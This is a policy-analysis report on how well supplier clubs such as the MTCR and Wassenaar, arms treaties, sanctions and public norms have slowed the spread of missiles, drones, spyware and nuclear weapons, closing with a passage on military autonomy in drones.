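The members of a supplier club agree on a list of goods that need an export licence. Each government writes the list into its own law and decides each application itself. If it refuses one, it tells the other members so that the buyer can't order the same goods from a competitor in another member country. In the missile club, the other members should then refuse the same sale, a practice known as "no undercut". According to NTI, sharing refusals keeps any member from gaining a commercial advantage.

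The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) doesn't send inspectors to its members, and it can't punish a government that sells what it promised to withhold. Its handbook describes licensing as a matter of "sovereign national discretion" (MTCR, 2017). Members can change the shared rules only by consensus.

CoCom, an earlier and stricter club, operated from 1950 to 1994. The United States and its allies used this Paris-based committee to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. The members shared an enemy and made most of the relevant goods. Even so, in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied equipment that helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers.

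The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It includes Russia, and no member can veto another's sales. The Australia Group was formed in 1985 after Iraq had made poison gas partly from ingredients bought in the West. Its members control exports of chemicals, germs and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons.

### The missile regime

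Seven Western governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to keep states that might build a nuclear bomb from acquiring missiles to deliver it. The regime now has 35 members. Its strictest rule covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by the missile-defence specialist Tom Karako, reprints an account of how American officials chose these numbers in 1983. A nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. Officials based the distance on Korea, the most compact region where they expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A missile fired there from well behind the front line would need a range of about 300 kilometres to hit targets well beyond it.

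Anything over both thresholds is a Category I item, as are its main subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* require "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and allow them only rarely. The buyer's government must promise not to modify the items, copy them or pass them on without consent, and the seller must make sure the buyer keeps to the stated use. Members may not export factories for Category I items at all, because the buyer could then make the items and sell them to others.

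Category II covers many components, such as engines and navigation equipment, as well as complete drones that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever their payload. Members judge these exports case by case. They must also require a licence for unlisted goods if officials warn the exporter that the goods may be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Without this "catch-all" rule, a missile programme could order parts that had been left off the lists.

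#### Condor II

Condor II is the usual example of the Missile Technology Control Regime's (MTCR) success. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on a missile that would carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometres, using engineers and parts from European firms. In 1988 American customs agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California, for trying to ship missile materials to Egypt. European governments began to tighten their controls, and Egypt withdrew in 1989. Argentina cancelled the project in 1991 and joined the MTCR in 1993.

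Export controls were only part of the reason the missile project ended. Argentina had very little money, and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with Washington, which was pressing him to stop. The partners could not easily make the missile without imported parts, so the controls raised its price and delayed it long enough for the politics to change.

Karako also credits the regime with helping to stop or reverse missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Each case also has another explanation, such as Iraq's defeat in 1991 or South Africa's approaching change of government. These histories don't show how long the controls alone delayed any programme.

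The MTCR's thresholds were also useful outside export licensing. When Libya gave up its weapons programmes, negotiators used them to decide which missiles it could keep, as Karako recalls in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025). The thresholds gave governments a ready-made definition of a dangerous missile, which probably made an agreement easier to write.

#### Missiles from outside the club

North Korea did the most damage to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It obtained a few Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, learned to copy them, and sold them to Iran, Syria, Libya and others. In 1998 Pakistan and Iran each tested missiles based on North Korea's larger Nodong. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean cargo to Yemen and found 15 Scuds under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship go because it had no legal ground to seize the cargo. Neither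 North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the MTCR, which is not binding under international law.

China is not a member either, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, still described Chinese firms and agencies as the major source of missile equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. Ford was not a neutral observer, since he was then the American official responsible for the policy, but he made the point to defend the regime's members, whose restraint he praised.

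Other states mostly built their own missiles. India launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980 and used that rocket's first stage in the Agni missile, which it tested in 1989. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2016 without giving up its missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have wanted to join partly because membership helped to legitimise those missiles. Admitting India gave the MTCR another careful exporter, but it also showed other governments that a state could build missiles despite the controls and join later.

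### Two drones and the 500-kilogram line

MTCR members wrote the thresholds with missiles like the Scud in mind but also applied them to drones. The table uses approximate figures from manufacturers, armed forces and analysts. Ranges are for one-way flights, as the MTCR measures them.

| System | Maximum payload | One-way range | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B missile | 1,000 kg | 300 km | I |
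| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | I |
| Akinci (Turkey) | 1,500 kg | Several thousand km | I |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | About 3,000 km | II |
| Shahed-136 (Iran), single use | 50 kg | More than 1,000 km | II |

The TB2 falls into the MTCR's Category II only because it can't carry a 500-kilogram payload. The whole aircraft weighs about 700 kilograms at take-off, so it could not lift that much even with little fuel. Its range is far above the 300-kilometre threshold, since it can stay up for about 24 hours at roughly 130 kilometres an hour and so cover more than 3,000 kilometres. Its operators normally control it by radio from no more than about 300 kilometres away, but the MTCR's technical rules ignore the limits of a radio link.

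The Reaper easily exceeds both limits, so American officials had to start from a presumption of denial when an ally asked to buy one. Turkey, an MTCR member since 1997, could instead consider each TB2 sale on its merits.

Yet the difference in payload had little to do with what buyers wanted. A TB2 destroys vehicles with guided bombs that weigh about 22 kilograms. The drafters chose 500 kilograms because a crude nuclear warhead is heavy. Accurate guidance has since made light weapons useful in ordinary war. Designers could also build right up to the limit, as naval architects did with the 10,000-ton cruiser. China's Wing Loong II carries 480 kilograms under its wings, according to its maker.

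### How far armed drones have spread

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 633 transfers of military drones of every size between 1995 and September 2023. The increase is clearest in Africa, which received 33 transfers from 1995 to 2019, just over one a year, and 51 from 2020 to September 2023, about 14 a year. (CNAS's own annual averages, roughly two and nearly 13, don't quite match its totals.) Many of the later transfers were TB2s.

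Among the three main sellers of large armed drones, Turkey made 65 per cent of the 69 sales since 2018, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. These figures count each sale once, whether it was for three drones or a hundred. Small Wars Journal counts aircraft instead and puts China ahead in Africa, with 587 drones to Turkey's 291.

The November 2026 update of Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54 states with medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, up from the 48 Drone Wars UK counted in March 2025. Twenty-four of them first got such drones from Turkey, all since the start of 2021. A few of the entries are doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, Turkish forces may be flying the ones in Somalia, and contractors probably fly those in eastern Libya. About 50 is a safer figure for states that can operate the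 drones themselves.

Most single-use attack drones exported between 2022 and 2025 went to Ukraine or Russia. According to SIPRI data in Freedom Bunker's *These Are The World's Biggest Military Drone Exporters* (2026), 14 countries exported 16,822 military drones in those years, not counting most small commercial and racing-type models, and 97 per cent were single-use attack drones. The United States and Iran supplied 86 per cent of the total, nearly all to Ukraine and Russia respectively. Iran's Shahed gave Russia thousands of weapons. Turkey exported only 381 drones, but to 28 countries, more than any other exporter. Its TB2 gave many governments the ability to fly armed drones. The MTCR's strictest rule applied to neither the Shahed nor the TB2.

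### The United States reinterprets the rules

American officials began trying to loosen the rule on drones in 2017. Their proposal of March 2018 would have moved some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour from Category I to Category II, without reclassifying cruise missiles. The members discussed it for more than two years but could change the rules only by consensus, and some would not agree. Ford complained that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist", by which he presumably meant Russia, could block any reform.

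On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change on its own. The Reaper flies at little more than half the new speed limit, so the United States began treating it as Category II. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, reported that manufacturers had lobbied for the change for years.

Ford's legal argument was that a presumption can be overcome, as the presumption of innocence can be in a criminal trial. The guidelines partly support him, because they leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned, but they also allow Category I exports only on rare occasions. Unlike a trial, which considers the presumption for one defendant, the American policy overcame it in advance for a whole class of aircraft.

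Ford was more persuasive about the danger. A slow propeller-driven drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear bomb, and the Congressional Research Service cites RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of states turning drones into cruise missiles. He also argued that American refusals merely left the market to sellers who attached fewer conditions.

There were three main objections. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said the decision would let others ignore international restraints and would win few customers, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones outside Category I. Senator Bob Menendez feared sales to governments that abuse human rights. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that the same reasoning could later justify exports of ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, because armies now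 routinely used those too.

President Biden kept the 2020 policy and in January 2025 gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners. The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an unnamed official who wanted the United States to be "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters reported that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

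Karako welcomed the decision but called it insufficient. He wants a presumption of approval for missile and drone exports to close allies, arguing that allies with strong conventional forces have less reason to want nuclear weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* predicted that other states would now reinterpret arms control agreements to suit themselves.

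#### Did the rule hold back American sales?

CNAS finds that the United States still rarely exported armed drones in the three years after July 2020, which suggests that the MTCR had not been the main obstacle. Other things held sales back. A Reaper costs several times as much as a TB2, Congress can object, and the Biden administration paused a sale of armed Reapers to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that the Trump administration had approved.

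Karako also argues that the MTCR is why Ukraine was flying Turkish rather than American drones when Russia invaded in 2022. But the United States still withheld large drones from Ukraine after loosening the rule, because officials feared that Russia would capture the technology. American officials and Ukrainian pilots also argued that Russian air defences would shoot Reapers down.

It is too early to judge the 2025 change. In November 2026 Drone Wars UK listed Chinese and Turkish armed drones in Saudi Arabia but no American ones. Most of its recent entries for American drones are for NATO members.

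#### Turkey's larger drone

Turkey's exports of its larger drone, the Akinci, give some support to the objection that other states would follow the American example. The Akinci is a Category I aircraft by its published payload, but Turkey has exported it to Azerbaijan, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali, Morocco and Pakistan, among others. Shephard's *Akinci* puts total foreign purchases at 218 aircraft for $6.81 billion, which is hard to describe as "rare occasions".

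Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reports that the Saudi contract includes technology transfer and joint production, which may conflict with the MTCR's firmest rule, the ban on exporting Category I production facilities. The details are not public, and a final assembly plant might not count as a production facility under the guidelines. The MTCR gives no outside body the power to decide whether Turkey broke the rule. The exports came after the American decision of 2020, but Turkey had its own commercial reasons to sell.

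### Hacking software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their dual-use list. Researchers had found European spyware on the computers of dissidents and journalists in Bahrain, Morocco and the UAE. The best-known products were FinFisher, from the British-German Gamma group, and a rival system from the Italian firm Hacking Team.

The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data, alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, deliver or command such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software itself would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop an exporter.

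#### The researchers' objection

The second part of the control alarmed researchers who look for security flaws so that they can be fixed. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it, then explains to the software's maker how the program works. If the researcher is in Germany and the maker is in California, that explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might then have to wait weeks for a licence while criminals used the same flaw.

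European Union countries began to apply the control around the start of 2015. That May, the United States published a draft rule that would have denied, by default, exports of tools that used previously unknown flaws. The draft drew more than 200 comments, most of them hostile, and Google said that it might need thousands of licences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications, according to the organiser.

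American officials dropped the draft and asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, and software that only installs updates the owner has authorised. The United States applied the amended control in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to the original, and included a broad exception for ordinary security work.

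The case of hacking software shows how much the effect of an export control depends on the wording of the control list. Defenders and attackers use nearly the same code, but the drafters first described the code rather than what people did with it. The 2017 amendment partly corrected this by exempting particular activities.

#### What happened to the spyware firms

In 2015 hackers published Hacking Team's internal files, which showed dealings with Sudan and Ethiopia. The next year Italy withdrew the firm's general export licence and required it to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Export controls gave both governments a legal basis to act, but Italy acted only after the leak and Germany only after campaigners filed a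 criminal complaint.

Other governments used the same controls to approve sales. Greece licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but uses its control lists. Its defence ministry licensed sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and opponents. In 2021 the United States put NSO on its trade blacklist instead of relying on the Wassenaar Arrangement.

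Licensing records are mostly secret, so nobody outside government can count how many sales the control stopped. The firms' continued success suggests it did not stop many. Governments that might refuse spyware exports also buy spyware, and some allow its sale to friendly states as a favour. Few governments have similar reasons to help another country build a long-range missile.

### Prevention, delay or other sellers

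None of these clubs completely stopped a technology from spreading. The best evidence that they slowed the spread comes from missiles in the 1980s and early 1990s, when a buyer needed many parts that mostly came from member countries. The delay was valuable in Argentina because the government decided in the meantime that it no longer wanted the missiles. North Korea and Pakistan still wanted them, so the controls only made their programs slower and more expensive.

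American refusals to sell large drones moved some sales to other suppliers. Saudi Arabia and the UAE asked the United States for armed drones, bought Chinese ones when it declined, and later bought Turkish ones. For a few years, the refusals seem to have left some buyers with worse drones rather than none. Several of Algeria's Chinese drones crashed, only one of Iraq's was working in 2019 according to an American military report, and Jordan was so dissatisfied that it put its own up for sale.

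Karako goes further, claiming that the controls helped create the drone and missile industries of Turkey, Israel and South Korea. This can't be true of Israel's drone industry, which was selling to the US Navy before the MTCR existed. It is more plausible for Turkey, which developed its own armed drones after the United States declined to sell it any. But Turkey's TB2 was a Category II aircraft, and the MTCR never stopped an American company from offering something similar. Turkey succeeded at least partly because it built a cheap drone, delivered it quickly and asked buyers few questions about how they would use it.

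A supplier club therefore seems to work only if its members make most of what a buyer needs and want to refuse the same customers. CoCom met both conditions for most of its existence. The MTCR met them for ballistic missiles in 1987, but less fully once North Korea began to export. Drone exporters never met either condition. The 2013 control on hacking software failed mainly on the second, because several of the governments that issued the licences wanted the sales to go ahead. The makers of advanced AI chips are few enough to meet the first condition.

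## Statistical studies and survey experiments

A case history can show that a missile programme ended after export controls tightened, but not what the government would have done without the controls. Statistical studies address this question by comparing many states, some bound by a rule and some not. The comparison is difficult because governments choose most of the rules that bind them.

### Why high compliance can mislead

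In the early 1990s some lawyers and political scientists observed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that governments break rules mainly because the wording is unclear, they lack money or staff, or circumstances change. On this view, consultation and technical help do more good than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought the conclusion did not follow.

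They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears similarly few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments tend to choose treaties they expect to keep, so a low rate of violations may only mean that the treaties require little.

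Downs and his co-authors therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and would both gain from lower ones, but each is tempted to cheat while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Each country deters cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for a time. With the values used in the model, threatening to stop for two periods can support a 5 per cent cut, but even threatening to stop permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If real treaties work this way, a world with little enforcement will have many shallow agreements that states keep and few deep ones.

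The early missile agreements fit this description. SALT I froze land-based launchers but let submarine missiles increase, and SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty and START I were much deeper, and neither set penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as evidence against their argument, because the Soviet plans used for comparison came from a political system that soon disappeared. That caution is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to refute, since anyone can attribute a deep treaty's success to a change in what its members wanted.

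Their main example of a deep arms treaty with many violations is the Washington Naval Treaty. Some of the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded her announced size by 20 per cent, but they also count the battleship Yamato, although the limits no longer applied when Japan built her. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were about 3,000 tons over the limit, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed that much extra for protection against air and submarine attack. The carriers' case looks more like the dispute over unclear wording that the other school describes.

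#### An invented example

Suppose that 160 states have joined a treaty banning a weapon and 20 have not.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 160 | 20 |
| States that seek the weapon | 8 | 8 |
| Share of all states | 5% | 40% |
| States ever tempted by the weapon | 10 | 10 |
| Share of tempted states that seek it | 80% | 80% |

A treaty can look very effective even if it changed nothing. Suppose 8 of 160 members and 8 of 20 non-members sought the weapon, so non-members sought it eight times as often. If only 10 states in each group were ever tempted, 80 per cent of the tempted states went ahead in both groups, and the treaty had no effect. The overall rates differ because 150 members were never interested, compared with 10 non-members.

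The answer changes if 40 members were tempted. If they had behaved like the tempted non-members, 32 would have sought the weapon, but only eight did, so the treaty could have stopped 24 of them. The conclusion depends on how many states were tempted, which governments have good reason to hide.

Membership of some real treaties shows this kind of sorting. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied all 109 states eligible to join a treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region. States with a history of military conflict or with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. These states have more reason or more ability to build a bomb, so they are the ones a treaty would most need to restrain.

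### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has an impressive compliance record, but statistical studies differ on how much the treaty itself contributed to it. Of 13 studies that looked for a link between membership and proliferation, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

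The data are part of the problem. Nuclear programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about when they began and ended. So few states have built a bomb that recoding a handful of events can change a result. The larger problem is that states joined the treaty for different reasons, which a list of ratifications does not record. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and some joined under one government and regretted it under the next.

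Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each state was to ratify the treaty. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with similar ones outside it, and compared how often states in the two groups pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, or about five-sixths lower.

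Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. The most important difference, how much a country's leaders privately want the bomb, is hard to measure because they may conceal it even from allies. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any method can settle the question, because nobody can assign states to the treaty at random.

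The number of non-members available for comparison also fell. By the end of 1998 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, and all but Cuba had nuclear weapons. Comparisons for later years therefore rest on a few unusual countries, and earlier comparisons depend on how well the researchers accounted for other changes over the decades.

A later statistical model, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, treats the decision to start a nuclear programme separately from the decision to abandon one. According to the model, the non-proliferation regime discourages states without a programme from starting one, but states that already have one are less likely to abandon it under the regime. This could be because the treaty deters less committed governments, so that only the most determined start programmes, rather than because the regime makes governments more stubborn.

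### Sanctions that governments see coming

Selection can also make a successful policy look like a failure. American sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear programme already under way, but fear of sanctions may have kept other governments from starting one. A list of imposed sanctions does not include those governments. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission has hidden most of the policy's effect.

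Miller found that American sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes but did not stop existing ones. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible to states that relied on the United States for trade and protection. The programmes that began after the laws passed tended to belong to isolated governments with little American trade or protection to lose.

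Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did between 1980 and 2014, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) claims that the deterrent effect of sanctions "largely accounts" for this decline. He also allows one exception to the finding about existing programmes, which is that a credible threat of sanctions can stop one if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, as he argues Taiwan did.

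The timing alone doesn't prove his case, because other things changed in the same period. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its export rules in 1978, and NPT membership was growing. Comparing states by their dependence on the United States is a better test, since those changes also affected states that were not dependent. But many dependent states were American allies, and American protection gave them a separate reason not to want a bomb. It is therefore hard to tell whether they held back because they feared losing that protection or because they were satisfied with it.

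If Miller is right, the deterrent will last only as long as American leverage does. Bell et al. (2023) argue that every factor behind effective American non-proliferation policy is declining, and that the United States will therefore have to offer more for each deal. Threats also work badly if compliance brings no reward, and Miller (2019) has urged officials to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful. That is difficult when one president can undo another's bargain. ISSF, which publishes reviews of security research, gives the example of President Trump's decision to abandon the Iran deal.

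### Which states acquire drones

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017) presented the first systematic dataset on the spread of military drones. States that faced territorial disputes or terrorist attacks were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it obtained the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than governments that mixed features of the two.

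A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), tracked which states pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. Regime type made no significant difference before 2011, but from then on non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. The study attributes the change to China, which had begun to export armed drones. States seeking status were also more likely to pursue them.

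Neither study estimates the effect of the Missile Technology Control Regime. But if a new seller outside the regime changed which governments obtained drones, a lack of sellers had probably prevented some governments from obtaining them earlier. This supports the view that supplier clubs can delay a weapon's spread until an outside seller offers it. The evidence is indirect, because uprisings or wars in several Arab states from 2011 also gave non-democratic governments new reasons to want drones. The data also end before Turkish sales began to surge in 2021, so the link with non-democracies may since have weakened.

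### Other treaties, and a count of 128

Researchers have done much less statistical work on other weapons treaties. The most useful study may be James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), which rated how states behaved in twentieth-century wars in several areas of law, including gas and the bombing of cities. States tended to treat an enemy as the enemy treated them, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. That fits the restraint over gas in Europe during the Second World War and suggests a treaty may help by making retaliation more predictable. But states chose whether to ratify, as with the NPT, so ratification may not have caused the difference.

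Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, rank 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how states check compliance. Agreements that give an independent body the right to inspect rank highest, followed by those that require states to report on themselves and then those that only let members raise concerns. About 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent, have no oversight. They also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

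These figures come from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, in which about 60 people worked with the university's arms control data. Some of the classification looks wrong. Wan and colleagues list SALT as an example of independent inspection, although both SALT agreements relied on national technical means. They also list the INF Treaty and START I, under which Americans and Soviets inspected each other without any independent body. Of the four examples they name from this period, only the Chemical Weapons Convention meets their definition.

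The zero for the 2000s is also doubtful, because five Central Asian states signed a treaty in 2006 that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required them to accept IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol. A count of new agreements also misses growth within old ones. For example, most of the states that now apply the Additional Protocol brought it into force after 2000. There were probably fewer new inspection systems after the 1990s, but inspection kept growing.

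Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile, but they do not compare how long agreements lasted with and without it. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, in which Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, had no inspectors and is still in force. A comparison would also face a selection problem, because rivals tend to ask for inspectors when they expect cheating.

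### Would the public support a nuclear strike?

A survey experiment avoids the selection problem because the researcher randomly assigns each participant a version of a story. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the story caused the difference. Scholars have used this method to study whether people hold to norms against weapons when breaking those norms would bring an advantage.

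Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), with about 750 American adults. Participants read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria and that the United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent, about 51 per cent did.

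The increase of about 32 percentage points suggests that many people object to nuclear weapons only when another weapon would work as well. Four-fifths avoided the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, so the result does not show that people have no objection at all. The experiment also held civilian deaths equal, which removed one of the main reasons people have for opposing nuclear weapons.

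Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) tested whether the number of civilian deaths affects Americans' support for a nuclear strike. In its scenario, the United States could end a war with Iran by invading, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Nearly 60 per cent of Americans surveyed said they would approve of the bombing, and approval was about the same whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

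Later studies have extended and qualified these results. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found no firm nuclear taboo among the public in any of the four countries. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery were more optimistic in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated the part of the Iran study about conventional bombing of a city and added questions about law and ethics. A strong majority of Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and Carpenter and Montgomery concluded that most would probably oppose such an attack if the laws of war were part of the public debate. Survey results therefore depend heavily on the order and wording of the questions, and in a real crisis lawyers and opponents would argue against the strike.

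### Opinion on autonomous weapons

Ordinary polls find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, Carpenter found 55 per cent against them and 26 per cent in favour. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries in late 2020 found an average of 61 per cent against and 21 per cent in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the Ipsos poll, but Carpenter's academic survey found a similar balance of opinion.

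*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) used two survey experiments to test how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. Opposition was strongest when the question mentioned neither of these circumstances, which is how most polls ask it.

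In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined the reasons for people's attitudes to autonomous weapons. In their large American sample, attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity produced opposition. If these findings hold elsewhere, campaigners who rely on the danger of errors could lose support as the technology improves, much as arguments about gas would have weakened if gas had become more precise.

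Officers know more about weapons than the public does and may have to fight beside autonomous ones. Jai Galliott surveyed several hundred trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy and found them less willing to serve alongside robots that were more independent. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. Competition with other armed forces may explain why. Officers' doubts about a weapon therefore do not reliably predict whether an army will buy it.

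### What hypothetical answers can show

Survey experiments are good at finding which facts change people's minds, but much worse at predicting how many people would support a real attack. A participant may be told that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, a certainty that no intelligence agency could offer. Participants also answer within a few minutes, and nobody will die because of what they choose.

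The public also doesn't order nuclear strikes. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) studied American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and other experts played the leaders, and found that most players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. War games are hypothetical too, but the players spent longer on their decisions than survey respondents do and had to deal with an opponent's response. Norms may therefore restrain leaders more than surveys of the public suggest, perhaps because leaders think about allies, precedents and retaliation.

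The experiments provide their strongest evidence against the claim that public opposition alone will keep a weapon out of use. In both the nuclear and autonomous-weapons studies, support rose when the weapon offered a clear advantage, which matches what governments did with submarines and bombers in the Second World War. The 61 per cent opposition to autonomous weapons that campaigners cite reflects peacetime opinion, mostly among people whose countries have not yet had to decide whether to fight without them.

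## Field evidence on the spread of military AI

Dozens of states own weapons that can carry out part of an attack without an operator. How many of these states own autonomous weapons depends on which part of an attack a weapon must carry out without an operator to count as autonomous.

### Degrees of autonomy

| What the machine does | What a person still decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its way without a pilot | The target and its location | Tomahawk cruise missile |
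| Marks likely targets on a screen | Whether each one is a target, and whether to attack | Reconnaissance drones on both sides in Ukraine |
| Follows a chosen target after the radio link fails | The target | Ukrainian attack drones with a guidance module |
| Selects and attacks targets | The area, the time and the type of target | Phalanx naval gun, Harpy loitering munition |

Only the systems in the last row meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and they include some of the oldest. The American Phalanx gun has protected ships from missiles since 1980. In automatic mode, its radar detects an approaching object, its computer calculates from speed and course whether the object threatens the ship, and the gun fires unless a sailor stops it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 states with similar defensive weapons. Israel's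 Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. It searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source. Israel has sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others.

These weapons work because their targets are easy to describe to a computer. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Even so, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft in 2003, killing three people. The battery crews could have overridden the computer but had only seconds to do so.

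#### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason Ukraine and Russia have moved towards autonomy. An operator normally steers a small attack drone by watching its video, which often breaks up in the last few hundred metres before the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone is low. With a guidance module, the operator marks the target while the video is still clear. A small computer on the drone then finds the same patch of pixels in each new frame and steers to keep it centred.

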